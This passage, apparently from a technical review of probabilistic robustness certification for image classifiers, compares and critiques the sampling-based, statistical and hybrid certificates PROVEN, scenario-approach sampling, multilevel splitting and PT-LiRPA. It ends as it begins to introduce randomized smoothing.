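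The definition of M becomes critical when there are many inputs. The theorem as printed uses the largest deviation of the whole linear function, so the exponent can't exceed 1.5 while failure is possible, and the bound on the failure probability can't fall below 22%. Certifying 99.99% coverage beyond the worst-case radius requires the standard version for sums of independent variables, in which M is the largest effect of any single input. For 784 equally weighted pixels, uniform noise and a risk of 1 in 10,000, that version raises the guaranteed gain for a linear margin from 6.5 to 10.8, compared with 13 under the normal approximation.

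On an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Li and colleagues report that using Bernstein's inequality instead of Hoeffding's increased the radius at 99.99% coverage by 53%, from 0.0212 to 0.0324. The noise affected only 15 pixels, so ‖A‖₁ is at most 3.87 times ‖A‖₂. Hoeffding's inequality improves on the worst-case test only when that ratio exceeds 4.29. The worst-case test on the same linear functions would therefore also certify the Hoeffding radius, so the baseline gains nothing from tolerating risk. The 53% improvement is also puzzling, because if the linear functions stayed fixed, the standard form of Bernstein's inequality would improve on Hoeffding's by at most about 26% for uniform noise in 15 pixels.

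The CIFAR-10 experiment includes a worst-case baseline from NeuroDiff, an incomplete verifier. Li and colleagues removed 1% to 15% of a network with five layers of 2,048 neurons and applied noise to 30 pixels. At 99.99% coverage, the radius was 2% to 9% larger than the worst-case radius with Hoeffding's inequality, and 9% to 20% larger with Bernstein's. Without exact radii for comparison, these gains may again include some of the relaxation gap.

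A sharper inequality can barely increase the radius PROVEN certifies on deep, fully connected networks, because the linear function limits that radius whichever inequality is used. On the preprint's four-layer ReLU network, the limit is only slightly above 0.01295, and Hoeffding's inequality already certifies 0.01288. The arctan convolutional network leaves more room for improvement, since its certified radius rises from 0.131 at 99.99% coverage to 0.230 at 5%.

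## Certificates from random samples alone

PROVEN's radius stops growing once its linear function becomes too loose, however well the network itself handles random noise. Anderson and Sojoudi use no linear function and instead run the network on randomly perturbed images, looking only at the resulting margins. Their method therefore works for any architecture and any noise that a computer can generate, including noise that is correlated between neighbouring pixels.

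### The smallest of N margins

To test a ball at a tolerated risk η, Anderson and Sojoudi draw N perturbations independently from the noise distribution and find the smallest margin among them. They accept the radius if that margin is not negative. The certificate then has a confidence of at least 1 − δ, provided that

N ≥ (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + 1).

For a risk of 1 in 1,000 and δ = 0.00001, the rule requires 2,000 × 12.51, or about 25,000 samples.

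The rule comes from the scenario approach, a control engineering technique that replaces a condition on a probability with the same condition on a finite number of samples. A shorter argument is enough for a single fixed radius. If more than a fraction η of perturbations fail, the chance that N independent draws all pass is below (1 − η)^N. At η = 0.001, this bound drops to 0.00001 after about 11,500 draws, so the published rule requires roughly twice as many samples as necessary.

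The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many pixels or neurons there are. It grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, so raising the confidence from 99.999% to 99.99999999% less than doubles it.

Any method that only counts failures needs on the order of 1/η samples, so certifying a very small risk takes a long time. A risk of 1 in a billion requires about 25 billion samples for each radius. On the MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, a search at a risk of 1 in 1,000 took 535 seconds on a laptop. At 1 in a billion, it would take about 17 years. Faster hardware would shorten the search but not reduce the number of samples. PROVEN's formula, by contrast, takes the same time at every risk.

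### Radii on MNIST

Anderson and Sojoudi tested fully connected MNIST networks with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and arctan neurons. They used uniform noise and ten images, with one randomly chosen rival class per image. They found each radius by bisection, drawing new samples at every step. The table shows their ReLU and tanh results at a risk of 0.1%. The worst-case radii are CROWN's certified lower bounds.

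| MNIST network | CROWN's worst-case radius | Sampled radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 layers of 20 | 0.0275 | 0.350 | 13 |
| ReLU, 3 layers of 20 | 0.0224 | 0.351 | 16 |
| ReLU, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0316 | 0.607 | 19 |
| ReLU, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0240 | 0.645 | 27 |
| ReLU, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0096 | 0.569 | 59 |
| tanh, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0223 | 0.498 | 22 |
| tanh, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0112 | 0.451 | 40 |
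| tanh, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.0068 | 0.473 | 69 |

At the same risk, the sampled radii are 620% to 4,300% larger than PROVEN's for the ReLU networks and 6,250% larger for the four-layer tanh network. For the sigmoid and arctan networks, the sampled radii are between 0.38 and 0.47, which is 16 to 57 times CROWN's.

Anderson and Sojoudi checked the ReLU radii by drawing more than 48,000 fresh perturbations around one image. At most 6 in 100,000 failed at the radii certified for a 0.1% risk, and at most 0.3% failed at those certified for a 25% risk. These rates are far below the limits because the method rejects a radius after a single failure. An exact binomial calculation would allow six failures in 25,000 draws at one fixed radius and still support a risk of at most 0.1% with 99.999% confidence. The true risk-tolerant radii are therefore probably larger than those in the table.

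Linear classifiers help explain why PROVEN's radius is so much smaller than the sampled one, because for them its linear function equals the margin. At a risk of 0.1%, the sampled radius was 7 to 44 times PROVEN's on the ReLU networks, but only about 1.6 times on the linear classifiers. At a risk of 25%, the factor for linear classifiers was 1.1 to 1.2. Most of the difference on neural networks must therefore come from the loose linear function, and only a small part from Hoeffding's inequality.

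### Separating tolerance from loose bounds

Reluplex computed the exact worst-case radii of the two small ReLU networks, so we can use the sampled radii to split their gain into two factors. For the larger networks, the smallest known attack bounds both factors.

| ReLU network | Total gain over CROWN | Factor from loose bounds | Factor from tolerating a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
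| 3 layers of 20 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 19.2 | at most 4.1 | at least 4.7 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 | 26.9 | at most 6.2 | at least 4.3 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 59.2 | at most 13.5 | at least 4.4 |

These factors are rough because the sampled radii are averages over ten images, while the exact radii and attack distances are averages over 100 other images. Correcting for this difference, as in the comparison with PROVEN, would raise the tolerance factors for the small networks to about 5.2 and 5.6.

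Tolerating a 0.1% risk thus enlarges the safe radius about fivefold on the small networks and at least fourfold on the large ones. Better worst-case methods could not remove this gain. It is well below the 16-fold ceiling for a linear margin that depends equally on all 784 pixels, as expected when some pixels matter more than others.

The total gain rises from 13 to 59 mainly because CROWN's radius shrinks. Between the two-layer and four-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, the sampled radius falls slightly and the attack distance stays almost the same. In the tanh networks, the sampled radius also drops by only 5% from two to four layers, while CROWN's drops by a factor of 3.3. We can't tell whether the nearest failures also move closer in the tanh networks, because we don't have exact radii or attack distances for them.

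### What a search over radii certifies

Unlike a worst-case proof, a sampled certificate doesn't cover the smaller balls inside the one it tested. *ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example. Suppose the input is 0 and failures occur only at distances between 1 and 2. Half of all perturbations fail in the ball of radius 2, but only 5% fail in the ball of radius 20. A search that tolerates a 5% risk could accept the larger ball even though the failure rate in the smaller one is ten times as high.

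When an image has many pixels, samples from a large ball provide almost no direct evidence about a smaller one. For uniform noise around an MNIST image, all 784 pixel changes stay within 90% of the radius about once in 10^36 draws. The definition of the risk-tolerant radius requires the failure rate to stay low at every smaller radius, which bisection doesn't check. Failure rates probably do rise with the radius for most images, as they did when Webb and colleagues measured them at many radii, but the certificate doesn't prove it.

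Testing many radii reduces the overall confidence, because each test is another chance to accept a bad radius by luck. Anderson and Sojoudi report the confidence of a single test for the whole search, but their sample rule requires enough draws to make up for this. With 25,000 draws, the chance of accepting a radius whose failure rate exceeds 0.1% is about 1 in 75 billion, so even after a thousand tests the total chance of such an error would be well below 0.00001.

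ProCerDCL uses fewer samples and doesn't have this slack. Li and colleagues designed it to check whether compiling a network into efficient code for particular hardware has changed its answers. They also use it to find the largest radius at which random noise rarely changes the class. By default, the test accepts a radius if the failure rate is at most 1%, rejects it if the rate exceeds 1.5%, and returns no verdict if the evidence is too weak. Each kind of wrong verdict has a probability of at most 1%.

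The test updates its limits on the failure rate after every draw and stops once they show whether the rate is above or below the tolerated level. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee when checked repeatedly, so ProCerDCL uses limits that hold at every check simultaneously. In 5,000 simulated runs with known failure rates above 1.5%, the test never accepted. But a search tests up to 22 to 32 radii, which lowers the confidence in its final answer from 99% to between 68% and 78%. Dividing the permitted error among the tests restores 99% confidence, requires about 1.5 times as many samples, and changes the radius by less than 1%.

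Sampling avoids the rounding problem of worst-case proofs because it runs the deployed network itself. However, the certificate applies only to the way the network was run during sampling. On one MNIST network, processing images one at a time instead of in batches of 256 changed 4 of 25,088 answers.

### Radii beyond the nearest attack

A sampled certificate can cover a ball in which attacks succeed easily. Li and colleagues found that their certified radii were usually several times larger than the Euclidean distance at which a gradient-based attack changed the class. In one test, they simulated storing four image classifiers' weights and intermediate values as 8-bit numbers, and the slope of the line relating certified radius to attack distance was between 3.8 and 6.5.

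A flat decision boundary would produce an even larger gain. For uniform noise in a Euclidean ball and a 1% risk, the linear formula predicts a factor of about 12 for MNIST and 24 for 32×32 colour images. The measured slopes may be lower because the boundaries curve, or because the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest failure.

The advantage disappeared when Li and colleagues restricted both noise and attack to nine pixels in the corner of an MNIST image. The median certified radius was then about 0.9 times the attack distance. This fits the earlier argument that tolerance gains little when few pixels can cancel each other out. It also reveals errors in the attack, because a radius that tolerates 1% failures should not be smaller than the distance to the nearest failure. Almost every search ended at a slightly larger radius where the samples included failures but were inconclusive,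 so the attack must have missed nearer failures on many images. Most of the radii also exceeded the full range of valid pixel values, so this experiment is a better test of the method than of resistance to realistic noise.

Noise also produces unrealistic pixel values in ordinary MNIST experiments, because noise centred on a black pixel makes it darker than black half the time. When Li and colleagues clipped these values on one MNIST network, they removed half of the noise on the black background, and the certified radii became 1.55 times larger. Anderson and Sojoudi also draw samples from the whole ball, so their radii are not directly comparable with measurements of clipped or naturally occurring noise.

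A large certified radius under random noise doesn't reliably identify the images that are hardest to attack. The correlation between certified radius and attack distance was between 0.71 and 0.93 on four representative networks, but between −0.07 and 0.20 on the ImageNet versions of ResNet.

### Estimating failures too rare to count

Multilevel splitting estimates very small failure probabilities by breaking them into a product of larger ones. A failure may occur once in a billion draws, but a margin in the lowest tenth occurs once in ten. Webb and colleagues use this as follows:

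1. Draw 10,000 perturbed images and find the margin that separates the lowest tenth from the rest. This margin is the first level.
2. Discard the images above the level and replace them with copies of those below it.
3. Move each image through the ball in small random steps, typically up to 1,000 of them. Under uniform noise, reject any step that leaves the ball or raises the margin above the level.
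4. Find the lowest tenth of the new margins, and repeat until the level reaches zero.

Each completed level multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1. If 30% of the images have failed after eight levels, the estimate is 0.3 × 10⁻⁸, or 3 in a billion. This estimate takes about 80 million runs of the network, while Anderson and Sojoudi's rule requires 25 billion for a risk of 1 in a billion.

However, the result is an estimate with no stated confidence. The theory assumes that the random steps spread the images perfectly across the region below each level. With a limited number of steps, the copies may stay close to their starting points and miss a separate pocket of failures. Any failure the method finds is real, but finding none does not prove worst-case robustness.

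In the collision-detection experiment, a typical run took about 3 seconds, while ten billion plain draws took 3 minutes. Webb and colleagues then tested networks with two layers of 256 neurons on ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They estimated the failure probability at many radii and found that it fell smoothly as the radius shrank. The estimates matched those from five billion plain draws wherever failures were common enough to count, but estimates for the rarest failures couldn't be checked this way. For the same failure probability, the radius was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

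CIFAR-10, with about four times as many inputs, needed more random steps for similar accuracy. The method also worked on a network with about two million parameters that sorts photographs into 100 classes. Each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes, while five million plain draws took about an hour.

Running this procedure for thousands of images is slow. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) speeds it up by assuming that the margin under small random noise is normally distributed. This is reasonable if the margin is nearly linear and many pixels contribute to it. An average margin of 10 with a standard deviation of 2 then implies a failure probability of about 3 in 10 million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate it. But small departures from the normal curve matter most for rare failures, so the method calibrates its estimates with multilevel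 splitting.

Webb and colleagues also compared their estimates with a worst-case verifier, Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation. They used that relaxation to retrain an ordinarily trained MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. At several stages of the retraining, they estimated failure probabilities for 50 test images at radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1, the probability of failure was already negligible for most images before the retraining. The retraining reduced it at 0.2, but at 0.3 the network began to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data.

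At radius 0.1, the verifier gives a lower limit on the share of images whose ball contains no failure. Multilevel splitting is meant to give an upper limit by counting the images whose estimated failure probability is below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 in 10^109. The comparison covers only the later stages at 0.1, the smallest radius, because the verifier ran out of memory in the early stages and at larger radii.

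Even such an extreme threshold can't show that a ball is free of failures. For a linear margin that depends equally on 784 pixels, Hoeffding's inequality puts the failure probability below e⁻²⁵⁰ in a ball up to 25% larger than the exact worst-case radius. Multilevel splitting would count that ball as safe, but an attacker could find a failure in it immediately. An image between the two limits may therefore have no failures, which the verifier could have shown with tighter bounds, or it may have failures too rare for random noise ever to reach.

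### Guarantees for images not yet seen

All these certificates concern noise around known images. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) instead sample images to estimate how close the nearest failure is likely to be for a new image. For each sampled image, they record the network's softmax score (the probability it assigns to its chosen class) and the distance to the nearest failure, as estimated by an attack or a verifier. They then find the smallest distance among the images with at least a given score.

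In the stricter setting, the guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, for every score that is common enough in the data, fewer than 1% of images with at least that score have a recorded distance below the smallest one in the sample. Covering all scores and distances at once requires 989,534 images, whereas about 46,000 would be enough to test a single score-distance pair chosen in advance at the same underlying risk of 1 in 10,000.

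This guarantee allows a small share of images to fail, and its strength for the rest depends on how Blohm and colleagues measured the distances. A sound verifier rules out every failure in the ball around each remaining image, whereas an attack rules out only the failures it can find. They used both on MNIST but only an attack on CIFAR-10. Results on fresh test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 of 230 runs on 40 networks. Many of the exceptions came from particular splits of the data, which may not have represented the test images well.

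Such differences matter because Blohm and colleagues had to approximate the data distribution by adding noise to existing images. Their theorem allows for a mismatch by adding its size to the tolerated risk and subtracting it from the share of images with a high enough score. The mismatch is measured in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With the strict settings, a mismatch of only 0.001 raises the permitted share of exceptions from 1% to 12%.

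Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, object to stacking probabilities in this way. A sampled certificate already has a failure rate and a confidence level, and a statement about a whole dataset adds a third percentage. They argue that such measures are hard to interpret and that each tolerance needs its own justification. They propose tower robustness instead, which they assess with hypothesis tests. It is based on the tower law of probability, under which the average of the averages for individual images equals the overall average.

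A single average is easier to read, but it can hide where the failures occur. An overall failure rate of 1% could mean that 1% of perturbations fail around every image, which spreads a small risk across all users, or that every perturbation fails around 1% of the images, which makes failure certain for a few users.

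## PT-LiRPA: sampled neuron ranges inside a worst-case method

Sampling the margin says little about the rare failures that an attacker would look for. CROWN covers every input in the ball but often stops far short of the nearest failure. Marzari and colleagues combine the two approaches in a method called PT-LiRPA, which keeps CROWN's calculation but estimates the range of values entering each neuron from random samples. (LiRPA, or linear relaxation-based perturbation analysis, is the family of methods that includes CROWN, and PT stands for "probabilistically tightened".)

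The lines that CROWN draws around a neuron depend on the limits l and u of the values entering it, and limits that are too wide loosen the final bound. Sampled limits can't be too wide, because some input in the ball produces each sampled value, but they can be too narrow. The lines may then fail to enclose the neuron over the whole ball, and the resulting bound may lie above the true margin.

### From samples to a bound

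PT-LiRPA tests a ball as follows:

1. Draw n images uniformly from the ball and run the network on each. The main experiments use 350,000.
2. For each neuron, sort the values entering it from smallest to largest, Y₁ to Yₙ. Y₁ and Yₙ are the provisional limits.
3. Widen both limits. The lower one moves down by (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1), and the upper one moves up by the same formula applied to the two largest values. Here p is the permitted probability that a limit is still too narrow, and a describes how quickly the values thin out near that end.
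4. Run CROWN, or a related method, with these limits.

In the last step, CROWN still takes the minimum of its linear function over the whole ball, so it allows for every pixel moving in the harmful direction at once, whereas PROVEN relies on random changes cancelling out. A larger radius from PT-LiRPA therefore comes from tighter lines, not from failures being rare.

Marzari and colleagues illustrate the method on the small two-input network used earlier to compare fast methods, with a ball of radius 2 and 10,000 samples. The value entering neuron r has a true maximum of 22, but interval bounds give 28. The table shows how the limits affect the lower bound on the margin. The row for exact limits is an added calculation.

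| Limits used for the neurons | Upper limit for r | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 28 | −42 |
| Samples, widened | 22.28 | −34.91 |
| Samples, not widened | 21.9 | −34.4 |
| Exact | 22 | −34.55 |

The true minimum is −33, so better limits remove most of CROWN's error in this example, and the lines cause the rest. Without widening, the samples give a bound slightly above the one from exact limits because some of the sampled limits are too narrow.

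Even after widening, the upper limits for the values entering p and s are 6.99 and 19.92, slightly below the true maxima of 7 and 20. These errors are too small to make the final bound wrong. With only two inputs, though, 10,000 samples come very close to every corner of the ball, which they can't do for an image.

### What Wilks's tolerance limits guarantee

The paper offers two guarantees, and the weaker one doesn't need the widening step. It relies on a 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks on tolerance limits. Suppose we want a lower limit that holds for a share R of the ball. The smallest of n samples is such a limit unless every sample misses the lowest 1 − R of values, which happens with probability Rⁿ. The confidence is therefore 1 − Rⁿ, whatever the distribution of the values. For 99% coverage with 99% confidence, 459 samples are enough.

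Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, state this result for a minimum or a maximum separately. PT-LiRPA applies the same formula to both ends of a range at once, which requires more samples. The confidence that a range from the smallest to the largest sample covers a share R is

1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ,

so 99% coverage with 99% confidence takes 662 samples.

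A network has many neurons, and the limits have to hold for all of them together. For m neurons, coverage R and confidence ψ, PT-LiRPA's formula requires this many samples per neuron:

n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

For the two-input network, which has four hidden neurons, the formula gives about 24,000 samples for 99.9% coverage with 99% confidence, although the paper describes 10,000 as sufficient. For 1,024 neurons, 99% coverage with 99% confidence requires about 1.2 million samples per neuron. The experiments use 350,000, which guarantees only 96.6% coverage, or 95.8% with the formula for both ends of the range.

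This guarantee is sound but inefficient for certifying coverage. Anderson and Sojoudi look only at the margin. If all 350,000 sampled margins at a fixed radius are positive, we can be 99% confident that at most 0.0013% of perturbations fail. With the same samples, PT-LiRPA's formula gives a limit of about 3.4%, roughly 2,600 times as high. PT-LiRPA also requires CROWN's bound to be positive at the worst corner of the ball, which a coverage guarantee doesn't need.

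Marzari, Bicego and colleagues use Wilks's result more directly. They look for boxes of inputs that produce a chosen output, and accept a box only if every one of n fresh samples from it produces that output. With R = 0.99 and 459 samples, they can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box has the chosen output, though up to 1% may not.

### The claim for every point

PT-LiRPA's second guarantee is much stronger. If each widened limit is correct with probability at least 1 − p, all 2m limits of a network with m neurons are correct with probability at least 1 − 2mp. When they are all correct, CROWN's bound holds for every point in the ball. With that confidence, a positive bound would rule out all failures, so the residual risk would be zero.

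The widening formula comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest and smallest values in samples. Suppose the share of the ball with values within t of the true minimum l* grows in proportion to tᵃ when t is small. For a neuron that depends linearly on two inputs, a is 2, because these values occupy a small triangle in one corner. The spacing of the lowest samples then indicates how far away the minimum is. PT-LiRPA estimates a as

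log ν / log((Y_ν − Y₃)/(Y₃ − Y₂)),

where ν is about 50,000 for 350,000 samples.

The exponent in the published widening formula appears to be inverted. Under the assumption about tᵃ, the quantity ((Y₁ − l*)/(Y₂ − l*))ᵃ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in large samples. It follows that, with probability 1 − p, the minimum lies no further below Y₁ than

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1).

The paper has −a where this formula has −1/a. For small p, the published correction is too small by a factor of about a². It also shrinks as a grows, although a large a means samples rarely come close to the minimum.

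Extreme value theory also assumes that the sample is large enough for many points to fall near the minimum. Marzari and colleagues first derive a limit without this assumption, from the chance that a sampled point lands near the minimising input, but they acknowledge that it can be too loose to be useful when there are many inputs. This is because almost no points then land near the minimum, which also makes the assumption fail.

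If a first-layer neuron has equal weights on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, its true range in a ball of radius ε extends 784ε on either side of its starting value. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel, so the most extreme of 350,000 samples is typically only about 75ε from the starting value, less than a tenth of the way to the end of the range. Reaching halfway would take more than 10⁴² samples.

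First-layer neurons don't need sampling. Their inputs are linear in the pixels, so CROWN already computes their exact limits, and any narrower limits would exclude values that can occur.

### The confidence level and the reported gains

For 99% confidence over 1,024 neurons, 2mp must be at most 0.01, so p can't exceed about 0.000005. More layers require an even smaller p. Marzari and colleagues say their radius experiments meet this condition, but they measured the size of the correction at p = 0.01. At that value, 1 − 2mp is about −19, so there is no guarantee. Even if the correction worked as intended, on average up to 20 of the 2,048 limits could be wrong.

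The difference matters because the correction is roughly proportional to 1/p. For one image and six MNIST networks, with 350,000 samples and p = 0.01, the correction averaged 8.3% of the smallest value observed at each neuron. Reducing p to 0.000005 would make it about 2,000 times larger, or roughly 170 times the smallest observed value. More samples help little, since going from 10,000 to 350,000 reduced the average correction only from 10.2% to 8.3%.

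The paper calls these percentages estimation errors, but the percentages measure the size of the correction, not the distance to the true minimum. A correction may be small because the samples came close to the minimum or because the formula underestimated the remaining distance. Marzari and colleagues also chose the setting that determines ν partly because it kept the correction small, but a small correction doesn't show that the resulting limits were correct.

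A further experiment varied the confidence per neuron from 80% to 99.9% on the MNIST ReLU network with two layers of 1,024 neurons. PT-LiRPA's output ranges were tighter than those of α-CROWN, the version of CROWN with adjustable slopes, up to 99.5% confidence and looser above that. The same happened on a tanh and a sigmoid network. The claim for every point requires about 99.9995% per neuron, far above the level at which the advantage disappeared. The same setting therefore seems unlikely to have produced both the larger radii and the stated 99% confidence.

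The neuron with 784 equal weights shows why no choice of p works well. At p = 0.01, the published correction typically extends the sampled limits to only about a fifth of the true range, so this setting is unsound. At p = 0.000005, it makes them around 200 times too wide, which is much worse than the exact limits CROWN already computes.

### A false certificate from one neuron

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to break the second guarantee. This example is not from the paper. Let S be the sum of the changes to all 784 pixels, and let

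h = max(0, S − 60), margin = 10 − h.

In a ball of radius 0.1, S can reach 78.4, which gives a margin of −8.4. The nearest failing input has every pixel raised by 70/784, so the exact worst-case radius is 0.0893. CROWN finds this radius exactly because its upper line meets the ReLU at the upper limit.

The largest S among 350,000 random samples is typically about 7.5, so the neuron's sampled inputs stay near or below −52. With one neuron, p = 0.005 is enough for 99% confidence. The published correction usually adds around 15 to 25 to the upper limit, which leaves it far below zero. PT-LiRPA then treats the neuron as inactive, computes a margin of 10 throughout the ball, and certifies a ball that contains failures. With the exponent corrected, it would still certify this ball in roughly a quarter of runs, while 99% confidence allows at most 1%.

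The certificate would be excellent as a statement about random noise, because by Hoeffding's inequality fewer than 1 in 10¹³⁵ uniform perturbations in this ball cause a failure. But an attacker can cause one just by brightening every pixel by slightly more than 0.089.

This network is artificial, and trained networks may behave better. But the example shows that the claim for every point can't hold for all networks, so the claim needs an additional condition on the network.

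### Reported radii

The main experiment compares PT-LiRPA with CROWN on ten random test images per network. The table gives the average radii, and its last column shows the gain that PROVEN's 2018 preprint reported over its own CROWN baseline.

| Network | CROWN | PT-LiRPA | Gain | PROVEN's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.03566 | 0.0558 | 1.56 | 1.76 |
| MNIST, ReLU, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.03112 | 0.06652 | 2.14 | 1.47 |
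| MNIST, tanh, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.01827 | 0.02949 | 1.61 | 1.31 |
| MNIST, tanh, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.01244 | 0.0257 | 2.07 | 1.21 |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.01975 | 0.05506 | 2.79 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.002412 | 0.00874 | 3.62 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.001984 | 0.00471 | 2.37 | 1.11 |

Marzari and colleagues report that PT-LiRPA's radii are up to 3.31 times PROVEN's, but they copied PROVEN's radii from the PROVEN paper because its code was unavailable, so the images and settings differ. On the three-layer MNIST ReLU network, CROWN's average radius is 30% larger in the new experiment than in the PROVEN paper, which suggests the new images were easier to certify. Dividing each method's radius by the baseline from its own experiment partly corrects for this. PT-LiRPA's advantage on that network then falls from 1.9 times to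 about 1.45 times, and on the two-layer ReLU network PROVEN has the larger gain over its baseline.

The two methods also certify different things. PROVEN's radius allows 0.01% of perturbations to fail, while PT-LiRPA's is supposed to allow none, with 99% confidence. (The paper also compares PT-LiRPA with randomized smoothing, which certifies a different, noise-averaged classifier.)

PT-LiRPA's gains are larger on the deeper networks, where CROWN's bounds are looser. This is what one would expect if narrower neuron limits caused the gains. But the averages are uncertain. On the two-layer tanh network, PT-LiRPA's radius has a standard deviation of 0.025 across the ten images, almost as large as the average.

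PT-LiRPA increased certification time from 38 to 55 seconds on the three-layer MNIST ReLU network and from 26 to 82 seconds on the five-layer CIFAR-10 network. Marzari and colleagues attribute less than half a second of each total to sampling, and the rest to the longer search for a larger radius. That sampling time seems too low for CIFAR-10. Running 350,000 images through the network takes more than 10 trillion operations, or about a third of a second at the usual peak speed of their graphics card, and the search did this 120 times. Sampling may therefore account for much of the extra time.

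### Do the certified balls contain failures?

Any ball larger than the exact worst-case radius contains a failure. If the second guarantee held, PT-LiRPA's radius could therefore exceed the exact one only when the sampling went wrong, at most 1% of the time. A consistent gain over a truly exact baseline would refute the guarantee that every point in the ball is safe. A valid gain from PT-LiRPA can only come from recovering part of the relaxation gap, not from tolerating risk.

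No exact radii are available for the networks in the table, but attack distances provide a partial check. PT-LiRPA's radii are 43% and 45% of the average attack distances in the Fast-Lin paper for the two- and three-layer MNIST ReLU networks, and 22% for the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. This comparison gives no sign that the balls PT-LiRPA certified typically contained failures, but the image samples differ, and averages can't rule out failures in the certified balls of individual images.

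The radii could therefore be correct in most cases even though the argument for them is wrong. If few neurons near an image switch between active and inactive, the network is almost linear there, and lines based on sampled limits may approximate it well. CROWN's last step then finds roughly the worst perturbation of that nearly linear function. PT-LiRPA would then give a useful estimate of the exact radius, but not a certificate with 99% confidence.

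A comparison with exact output ranges supports the same conclusion. In an earlier version of the paper, Marzari and colleagues added PT-LiRPA to α-CROWN for the image on which α-CROWN alone gave ranges for the ten class scores that were 33% to 48% wider than the exact ones. With PT-LiRPA, the ranges were only 11% to 26% wider and still contained the exact range for every score.

That ball was an easy case because α-CROWN alone could certify it. At larger radii, sampled limits are more likely to miss a switch that matters. A better test would compare the methods at the radius PT-LiRPA certifies, or on the networks with 20 neurons per layer whose exact radii Reluplex has computed.

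### Gains over newer worst-case methods

The earlier version's gain of at least 1.5 over newer relatives of CROWN was for the two-layer ReLU network alone. The published version adds a tanh network and a sigmoid network:

| MNIST network | Gain over α-CROWN, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN |
|---|---|
| ReLU, 2 layers of 1,024 | 1.50 to 1.60 |
| tanh, 2 layers of 1,024 | 1.40 to 1.46 |
| sigmoid, 4 layers of 1,024 | 1.58 to 1.86 |

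On the ReLU and sigmoid networks, PT-LiRPA gained least over GCP-CROWN, which adds constraints to tighten its bounds. This is consistent with PT-LiRPA mainly recovering the relaxation gap.

The claim for every point could also be tested on the ReLU network. β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN can run inside branch and bound, which gives the exact answer for a ReLU network if it finishes. If these baselines had reached the exact radius, a gain of 1.5 would mean that PT-LiRPA certified balls that contain failures. The much larger attack distance on this network makes it more likely that the baselines stopped early. Longer runs on the same ten images could show whether they did.

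### Competition benchmarks

Marzari and colleagues say they aim to complement formal proofs by providing information about cases that a worst-case verifier can't settle in the time available. To test this, they added PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN and ran the verifier with and without it on four benchmarks from VNN-COMP, the verification competition.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Unresolved by α,β-CROWN | Unresolved with PT-LiRPA | Time, α,β-CROWN | Time, PT-LiRPA |
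|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 26 s | 16 s |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 90 s | 92 s |
| CIFAR-10 with uneven brightness | 16 | 2 of 72 | 0 of 72 | 1,554 s | 409 s |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 6 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1,430 s | 426 s |

PT-LiRPA declared safe all eight cases that α,β-CROWN could not resolve. On the rest, both versions reported the same numbers of safe and unsafe results for every benchmark. Tighter limits saved time on the harder problems but not on the lattice networks, where a quick attack or a few splits often resolved the case without them.

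The matching results are only weak evidence that PT-LiRPA avoids false certificates. The method runs a gradient attack before it samples any neurons and reports a failure as soon as the attack finds one. The 24 unsafe cases therefore test the sampled limits only where the attack missed a failure that a proof-based verifier later found. The paper doesn't report how many such cases there were.

Sampling also works much better on some of these benchmarks than on others. The CIFAR-10 benchmark describes each change in brightness with 16 parameters, and 350,000 samples can cover more than half the range of a neuron that depends equally on all 16, but less than 3% of the range of a neuron that depends equally on 9,408 inputs. Six of the eight new answers come from TinyImageNet, where the sampled limits are least reliable.

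The evidence for those six cases is that a gradient attack failed and an approximate bound was positive. This could help an engineer decide which cases to run through an exact verifier for longer, but it doesn't justify 99% confidence that no failure exists.

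## Randomized smoothing: a worst-case radius for a different classifier

PT-LiRPA can't guarantee that every point in a ball is safe, because random samples almost never include the points an attacker would choose. Randomized smoothing does get this guarantee from random samples, but only by replacing the classifier. The new classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. The guarantee applies to this majority vote, not to the network itself.

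Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call the network the base classifier and the vote the smoothed classifier. The noise is Gaussian and independent in every pixel, with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the base classifier assigns a noisy copy to the winning class. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

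R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

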